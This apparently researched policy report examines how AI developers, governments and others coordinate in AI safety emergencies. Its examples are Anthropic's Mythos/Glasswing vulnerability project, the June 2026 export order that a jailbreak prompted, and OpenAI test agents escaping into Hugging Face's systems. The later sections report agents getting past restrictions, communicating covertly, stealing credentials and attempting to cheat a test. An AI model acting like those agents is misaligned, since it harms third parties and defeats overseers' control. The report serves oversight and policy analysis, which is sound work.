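# How AI developers, governments and civil society coordinate in a shared AI safety emergency

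## Shared AI emergencies and what coordination requires

A shared AI safety emergency is a serious harm from an advanced AI system, or an imminent danger of one, that needs action by several organisations, none of which controls the whole response. Almost any such emergency would involve frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), the firms that rent out computing power, public authorities, and those harmed or at risk.

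The AI field has little practice at coordinating in emergencies, while public health, nuclear power and computer security have decades of it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that developers' published policies make firm commitments on prevention, such as testing a model and holding it back if the safeguards aren't ready, but fall short on how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention fails.

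### One company's problem, or everyone's

To judge whether an AI incident is a shared emergency, it is more useful to ask whether the organisation that finds the problem could stop it alone than to ask how severe it is. Most incidents are not shared emergencies. If a chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice, for example, the company behind it can withdraw the model the same afternoon, and that usually ends the matter, however bad the advice was.

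*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and applies it to ten incidents. It classifies five as "escalate", two as "alert" (other countries should be told or offer help) and three as "discard", including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The paper is about coordination between countries, but part of its reasoning also applies to coordination between companies. It argues that raising the alarm before anyone is hurt is right when three conditions are all met: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself.

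In October 2026 the US standards agency NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. More loosely, a near miss is any event that did no serious harm but could foreseeably have done so. The definition of a control incident leaves out agents that an attacker has steered. That makes sense for an engineer looking for the cause, but it is too narrow for emergency planning, since a hospital that is losing its records needs the same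 help whether or not an attacker is involved.

### Who knows what, and who can act

The developer usually sees the first signs in its logs and has the most power over the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists a provider's options: cutting off access, going back to an earlier safe version, retraining, and restricting what agents may do. But the developer often can't see the damage. If a model helps someone work towards a weapon, the company has a record of the conversation, but whatever follows happens outside its systems.

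Cloud companies control the hardware, so they could suspend the machines if a system were copying itself between them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats this step as the compute provider's main contribution to an emergency response. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies that run AI products can disconnect them. They may well be the first to notice a problem, without knowing its cause.

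Governments have intelligence services and can compel action by law. Many US state laws let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* objects that legislators often wrote these laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and asks for objective, verifiable findings before anyone applies them to AI. An AI company's own warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny. This demand is reasonable but currently hard to meet. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found that detecting such incidents depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders.

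Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, are the obvious people to do that checking, but how much they know depends on their access. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer with continuing access close to an employee's, would know much more than one who gets a finished model for two weeks. Neither kind of evaluator can shut down a system. Campaigners cannot either, but they can take an employee's warning to the press or a legislature and keep drawing attention to an issue after officials have turned to other matters. Affected third parties know what broke and have evidence that investigators need, but they may never have heard of the developer whose system caused the damage.

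Many of these people have never met. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that most of the developers, data-centre operators and safety institutes that would have to diagnose an AI incident don't know how Australia's emergency management works, and that a crisis is a bad time for them to first meet the people who run it.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" almost interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large developers, separates them along roughly these lines:

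| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, before or between incidents | After a defined event, within a set period | Real time, once someone has spotted the incident |
| Direction | Back and forth among many parties | One way, usually from a company to a public authority | Depends on who can help |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containing the harm and recovering from it |

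In a hypothetical example of information sharing, a developer called Alder finds during tests in March that its coding agent sometimes leaves harmless scheduled scripts on machines it has finished using. Alder describes the behavior to the safety teams of four competitors, and two of them find it in their own models.

In May an agent working for a firm that supplies booking software to hospitals leaves similar scripts on forty rented cloud servers, and these overwrite patients' appointments. The law where Alder operates gives it a few days to notify a public authority, so Alder files a notice with the time, the model and the known effects. This step, called incident reporting, doesn't restore the appointments.

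The response happens at the same time. Alder cuts off the agent, but this has limited effect because the scripts run without it. The cloud company has to find and suspend the servers. The software firm changes its passwords, the hospitals switch to paper, and the authority asks other developers whether their customers are seeing the same thing. If the cloud company had heard about the scripts in March, it could have searched for them in the first hour, but only developers took part in that exchange.

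Alder's finding in March was a near miss, and there is disagreement about how to handle near misses. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit them better, because broad legal duties would overwhelm regulators with reports and make companies wary of talking to each other. Its members are also the companies that those duties would bind. Gomez and colleagues make near misses a formal criterion that can lead to an alert. They point to aviation, where international rules require an investigation of near misses on a no-blame principle. Aviation is at least evidence that people can be candid under a legal duty if they aren't punished for what they disclose.

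The Forum seems plainly right that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. Speed makes this problem worse. At a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, people warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If so, much of the response has to exist beforehand as a standing arrangement, with agreed roles, contacts and procedures.

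### Why there is too little preparation

This kind of preparation costs money, and most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose five companies can each put $10 million into a joint response team. Each $10 million contributed reduces every company's expected losses by $4 million, whether or not that company contributed.

- If all five pay, each spends 10 and saves 20, and ends up $10 million ahead.
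- If four pay, the company that holds back saves 16 and spends nothing. It is $16 million ahead, and the other four are $6 million ahead.
- If only one pays, it spends 10 to save 4 and loses $6 million.

Whatever the others do, a company is $6 million better off if it doesn't pay. If all five act in their own financial interest, there is no team, and each forgoes the $10 million it could have had. Economists call the team a public good because nobody can keep non-payers from benefiting. The hospitals in the Alder case would also benefit without paying, so the true shortfall is larger than the companies' losses alone.

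The example is too pessimistic in one respect. A company large enough to save more than $10 million by spending $10 million would pay whatever the others did, and real companies may fear that one firm's disaster will bring regulation on all of them. But Mengesha identifies obstacles that the arithmetic leaves out. Keeping plans vague preserves a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and written triggers limit managers' discretion. A false alarm also damages a company's credibility immediately, while the harm from a missed one can build up unnoticed.

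Evidence about actual preparation is thin. In *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's opinion piece, Hengesbaugh (2026) says that few organisations have updated their crisis plans for AI incidents. Companies do seem willing to prepare when they themselves benefit. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies were planning for a public backlash.

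### What happens when nobody knows where the danger starts

The five-company example also assumes that each extra dollar buys the same amount of safety. In an emergency, spending often achieves little until it reaches a threshold, so a half-finished containment plan may contain nothing. This threshold improves the companies' incentives to contribute, provided they all know how much is enough.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student had €11, enough to buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten at €1 for a common pot. Each also had €20 that they couldn't spend, so that nobody would leave with a loss. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to every player, but if the pot fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying chips, the players proposed a group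 target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding.

When players know the threshold is 150 chips, each player's fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. A player who expects the others to contribute their share would be foolish to give less, since that would risk €15 to save at most €6. The problem then becomes whether players trust each other to contribute.

Uncertainty about the threshold undoes this. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty it takes and ran the game with five widths of range, 100 students to each. Think of a player deciding on one more €1 chip. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range ten chips wide, the chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50. The player buys it. If the range is twenty chips wide, the same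 chip is worth €0.75, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays back, and the player keeps the euro. In general, cooperation can sustain itself only if

width of the range ≤ X / (c − b),

where X is the loss, c the price of the last chip and b what each chip pays back to its buyer. Here that is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. The groups behaved much as the formula predicts:

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups, out of ten, certain to avoid the loss |
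|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 |
| 150 | somewhere from €10 to €20 | 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 (one group had a 7% chance) |
| 100 to 200 | somewhere from €10 to €20 | 0 (three groups had a 9% to 20% chance) |

The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 at a €15 loss are the same in both papers, so those groups are probably the same students.

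Players also made proposals and pledges before the game. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, they proposed a group total of 166 on average and pledged about 16 each, but the ten of them then contributed only 77 in total. Under this uncertainty, 82% gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98% gave at least what they had pledged when the threshold was certain. The most common contribution under uncertainty was ten chips, exactly the cheap ones. AI companies' published safety policies may be like the cheap chips and a delayed product like an expensive one, though this is only an analogy.

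Mengesha applies these experiments to AI but misreports one result. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the "location or consequences" of the threshold are uncertain, but all ten groups of students who faced uncertain consequences stayed safe. This matters for AI because much of the argument is about how bad things could get. If the experiments are any guide, agreement on where the danger begins would help cooperation more than agreement on its size. That agreement is missing, as Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

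Companies and governments could agree on a threshold of their own, such as a test result that obliges everyone to stop, but someone would have to enforce it. In the game, a shortfall automatically led to the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson for climate policy and point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. The equivalent for AI would be a backstop, an outside power such as a regulator or an insurer that acts if voluntary cooperation fails.

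The experiments are decent evidence for a mechanism, but they can't be used to estimate how often AI companies would fail to coordinate. In the poker-chip game, the players were students at one university, with €15 at risk and one round that counted after five for practice. They were all alike, and they knew the exact range and the odds. AI developers are few, unequal and in constant contact, and governments can compel them, all of which might make cooperation easier. But they also compete, so a company may profit from taking more risk than its rivals, and nobody can tell them the odds. The design of the game also matters. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a different game, in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about the prospects, though committed free riders took no notice.

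### Five questions for any arrangement

Some of what coordination requires is easy for an outsider to check. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades governments' capacity to respond by whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements with each other, and whether they have held exercises or handled real AI incidents since 2024. Those criteria say little about companies or money. A fuller set of questions would be:

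1. **Who convenes?** Some coordinating body has to have the task of calling the parties together and dividing the work. Mengesha notes that older regimes settle this in advance; US critical infrastructure, for instance, has a lead agency for each sector. Where no such body exists, an intermediary organisation, one that stands between companies, governments and the public and passes on information, money or independent judgement, may have to improvise the role.
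2. **What triggers action?** It could be a test result, a confirmed harm, or an official's decision. Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, favours protocols that institutions can activate without waiting for states to agree.
3. **What do the parties share, and under what legal protection?** Companies share less if it exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or loss of competitive advantage. A safe harbour, a rule that protects those who share or report from specified legal consequences, can remove some of that fear. Drawn too widely, it could also shield negligence.
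4. **Who pays, and on what terms?** Often the only party with enough money is a commercial funder, a company that pays for safety work and has a financial interest in its outcome. Then it matters whether the company can stop paying when it dislikes a finding, or decide who gets to read it.
5. **What happens when attention falls?** Contact lists go out of date and trained people leave. Without steady money, Mengesha warns, a monitoring system decays into periodic check-ins that give no early warning, and then it looks like a waste of money, which makes the next cut easier.

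## Claude Mythos, Project Glasswing and the June 2026 government order

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control. Anthropic could restrict access to its own model, but it could not remove the danger alone, because the flaws were in other people's software and it expected other developers to have similar models soon.

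Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes some of the software flaws the model had found. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine just by connecting to it. The video software FFmpeg had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

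Outside testers saw similar abilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

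### What members received

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to the model so that they could repair their software first. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

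Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also gave $4 million in cash: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which support open-source security, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits run out, members pay $25 per million tokens (small units of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

Anthropic offered $25 in credits for every dollar in cash. A credit costs Anthropic only what it takes to run the model, presumably less than the list price, and it introduces a possible future customer to the product. Cash can pay someone to fix the flaws found with credits, and fixing them turned out to be harder than finding them.

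### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be of high or critical severity, so the model rarely reported flaws that weren't real but often overestimated their severity.

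Anthropic follows the software industry's convention for disclosing flaws. It reports a flaw privately to the program's maintainers, then publishes the details 90 days after discovery or, if a fix appears within that time, about 45 days after the fix. An outside firm reproduces some of the flaws and writes them up before they are reported. Anthropic sends others straight to the maintainers, sometimes at their request, and these may include false alarms.

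Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count on a public dashboard, and a message on the Openwall (2026) open-source security list records the May figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| With a known fix | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a known fix doubled, while the number without one nearly tripled. (The November figures include flaws that other Claude models found.) In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of known fixes: the 90 days had barely started, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. By November the 90 days had run out for every flaw in the May column. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, about three in five would still have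 no known fix.

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix. Businesses repairing their own code went much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) summed up the company's position as "trust us". There is a good reason to keep an unfixed flaw secret, and the dashboard now names flaws once their disclosure period ends. It also lists a hash of each finding, a code computed from the details, so that readers can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The dashboard doesn't cover the 10,000 flaws in partners'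 own software, for which the public has little more than a total.

### Who was in and who was out

Anthropic chose the members, paid for their early use of the model and set the conditions. All the launch partners were American, and the Linux Foundation was the only non-profit among them. The named partners included no hospital, public authority or consumer group, although such organisations would suffer from attacks on the software. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to the model through their cloud services.

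Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic scheme, but many encountered the project mainly through the many new bug reports they received. Most organisations abroad had to wait for access. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. They came from more than 15 countries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

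Anthropic justified selective access by arguing that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and that fixing widely used software protects billions of people who never use the model. This is a good argument for limiting access and starting with the owners of important software, but it doesn't show that the developer should choose them. Anthropic partly conceded this in April, when it suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually be the best place for the work. In October, however, it moved Glasswing's members into the top level of its own Cyber Verification Program, which security teams apply to Anthropic to join.

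### The June order, by date

The US government had cooperated so far. MeriTalk's *Federal Officials* quotes a White House cyber official who on 14 May promised "open and proactive collaboration" with companies. The government surprised Anthropic a month later.

- **2 June.** President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release.
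- **9 June.** Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.
- **12 June.** At 5:21 pm Washington time Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).
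- **15 June.** Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington.
- **18 June.** Liccardo (2026), in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, a letter from a member of Congress to Lutnick, questioned this new use of export controls.
- **26 June.** Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the original order of 12 June as part of an ad hoc regulatory regime.
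- **30 June.** Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes.
- **1 July.** Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide.

Accounts differ on who lost access. The order covered foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not American users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The general shutdown was Anthropic's way of complying, though it's hard to see what else the company could have done that evening.

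When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations. It was still talking to the government about restoring access for the other American and foreign members of Glasswing.

### What the two sides disagreed about

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's security team took the finding to the White House. Reuters (2026), which saw Lutnick's letter, reported that officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specifics and that officials supplied only verbal evidence.

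Anthropic complied but called the decision a misunderstanding. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and had uncovered only minor ones. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. The company also wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

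Two weeks later, Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other models. In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic asked eight other models to do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and all eight succeeded. If that is right, blocking Fable 5 took very little away from a foreign intelligence service. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had an interest in getting the block lifted.

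The government's caution also looks more reasonable given Anthropic's earlier statements. On 22 May the company wrote that nobody had adequate safeguards for such models, and 18 days later it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's explanation is that it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch, and that the US government was among those who tested the result.

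Both sides compromised. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

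The episode also exposed the lack of any common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How much can an attacker do that existing tools don't already allow?
2. How many different kinds of attack does the technique help with?
3. How little effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
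4. How easily can other people find or obtain it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question. It might score fairly high on the third, since it needed little more than a plain request. The verdict would therefore depend on the weight given to each answer, and companies that sell models would choose those weights unless outsiders take part.

### The legal power

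Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

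The law firm found that the order was new in several ways. Commerce appeared to be controlling a model itself, while an earlier rule had covered only its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to grant power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce lacked it. The order also turned a rule about particular countries into a licence requirement for foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

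Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Commerce could have addressed this speculation by publishing the threat and the remedy it wanted. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which is some evidence against the suspicion. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with penalties three days after its own.

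### Hersman's fusion centre

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026), a GovAI researcher who once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, compares the episode to a "pickup game", in which the players make up the rules as they go. Her criticism applies to both the government and Anthropic, and the record supports it. Commerce stretched an export law and took two weeks to produce a list of trusted users. Anthropic had released a model with no way to exclude users by nationality, and began drafting a severity scale only after the order.

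She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent place where the government and frontier developers would combine what they know. The intelligence agencies and CAISI would take part, and the companies would help govern it. Either side could lend staff, which would let companies bear some of the cost.

The government would tell developers how hostile states and groups try to obtain weapons, so that safeguards address real methods. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, new findings about what their models can do, and signs of foreign targeting. They would not share identifiable user logs or trade secrets. Hersman wants a firewall to keep the shared material from being used for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and safe harbours for companies that report in good faith.

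Much of the government's material would be classified. A small core of people with security clearances would see it, and other experts would get one-time briefings on particular subjects. For everyone else, the centre would write "tear line" versions, which leave out the most secret parts. The centre would also have classified computers for testing models. Hersman would begin with biological risks, where she thinks the next crisis is likely and where companies and government have no established channel.

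### Would it have changed June?

A standing centre could have settled the factual question sooner. Staff from Anthropic, Amazon and the government could have worked together to run the technique on other models, perhaps within a day. If officials had secret grounds for worry, they could have explained them to someone at Anthropic with a security clearance.

But government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and Anthropic describes nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The main evidence came from a company's researchers, so sharing it didn't obviously need a classified network. The two sides lacked an agreement on which findings justify stopping a release and on who must consult whom first. Hersman's centre might produce such an agreement, but she doesn't propose giving the centre any authority over Commerce, so Commerce could still send the same kind of letter.

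Hersman's firewall is the hardest part to get right. Suppose Amazon had brought its finding to the centre. If the firewall kept Commerce from acting on it, the centre would have delayed the response to a possible emergency. If Commerce could act anyway, companies would learn that reporting a flaw can take a product off the market. Hersman might answer that an emergency halt is protective, not punitive, but she describes the June controls as "seemingly punitive". The rules would have to define in advance how to tell a protective halt from a punitive one.

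Staffing is another problem. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis, found that most of the talent works outside government and that hiring and clearance are too slow. These findings support Hersman's case for clearing people beforehand, but also suggest that the centre would take a while to become useful. Its cleared staff would have to be US citizens, which would exclude many of the developers' own specialists.

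Hersman's centre would also compete with federal projects. The Trump administration had already planned an AI information-sharing centre for critical infrastructure, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes a clearinghouse under the Treasury that will check software flaws and decide which patches go out first. The clearinghouse would do more for overworked maintainers than Hersman's plan, which gives them no seat. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* recommends building on existing channels and adds that the models' cyber skills follow a long-running trend. If so, everyone had time to prepare, and the improvisation is harder to excuse.

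Serious arguments support letting the government act quickly and alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. As S&P Global (2026) reported, he told members that the government had made its own assessment of the risk and needed no review by other departments. A company has a commercial reason to dispute any alarm about its product, and officials may have intelligence they can't share with it. The harm from waiting could also last longer than the harm from a needless suspension. Customers got Fable 5 back after 19 days, but a foreign intelligence service that had used those days to collect software flaws would still have had the flaws afterward.

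Acting quickly also had drawbacks. The order took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant to help, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the security industry. Members of Congress from both parties questioned Kessler's approach. The senior Democrat on the committee objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told another member that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary route.

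That makes export control a kind of backstop, but the government hasn't published the threshold for using it. In the poker-chip experiments, players cooperated poorly when they didn't know how much was enough. A developer that can't tell which jailbreak will lead to an order is in a similar position. The power to stop a release within hours still seems worth keeping, but it would do less damage if each order expired after a week or two unless independent testers, with clearances where necessary, had repeated the tests and confirmed the danger.

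## The OpenAI intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Each company held part of the evidence, and it took them several days to find out that they were investigating the same incident.

The damage was fairly limited. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test.

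### What each company knew

These dates come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the notice it published on 16 July.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
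| 5 July | | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents are in its systems | |
| By 16 July | Has removed the agents, told law enforcement and published a notice, without knowing whose agents they were | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
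| 19 July | | An alert leads staff to the test agents, and they begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced credentials OpenAI found | Realises that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced its credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response. It still told the public within days, while it was checking whether the attack had affected its customers' data.

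Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an AI system. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* lists some of the signs: the agents repeated actions that had already worked, ran huge numbers of operations in parallel and left thousands of lines of invented log text. But none of this identified the company running the agents. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it didn't know which model they used.

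### How they made the connection

When OpenAI first got in touch, it thought it might be one of the victims. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its investigation.

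The two companies found the link because OpenAI was trying to deal with stolen passwords. If Hugging Face already had the server name on 17 July, OpenAI could have recognised it that day, but a victim has good reasons not to show its evidence to every customer who asks. An intermediary trusted by both sides might have done better by collecting technical traces from Hugging Face and asking each frontier developer to check them against its own systems.

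The lost days mattered because OpenAI's tests were still running. Hugging Face could protect itself, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, and for most of that week OpenAI didn't know it needed to. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal network until 19 July and read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The earlier signals

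OpenAI had several chances to act before the intrusion. Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg that the company had known since late May that models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI concedes in its report that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

The people who saw those signals don't seem to have connected them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an internal team saw the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July weren't aware of the message board or its significance. They fixed a compromised software service and let the tests resume. OpenAI's later investigation also found that in May agents had used Hugging Face users' leaked credentials to create pages on Hugging Face's site, though OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

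On 6 July, a day after its responders found the compromised service, OpenAI told the service's developer, JFrog, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Security teams have a routine for reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it, but they had none for the more worrying news that test agents were working together and getting past their restrictions. OpenAI's May and June findings were near misses, and a warning about them could have helped other developers and likely targets.

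OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may pause a test. It also plans to assign someone to coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate". That wording leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, although one of its executives made a firmer promise in October.

### OpenAI's dispute with Reuters

On 24 July, Reuters journalists Satter, Seetharaman and Cai published an account based largely on unnamed sources familiar with the investigation. They reported that OpenAI noticed the hack only after Hugging Face had contained it and called the FBI, and that the companies first communicated about it on or around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said there were "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when Reuters asked her to describe them.

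OpenAI's August report differs from Reuters on the first contact because of the customer query on 17 July. The two versions are easy to reconcile, since neither company knew then that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's chronology supports Reuters on the main points, that there was strange behaviour before the intrusion and that OpenAI made the connection after Hugging Face's public notice. OpenAI hasn't said which other details, if any, Reuters got wrong.

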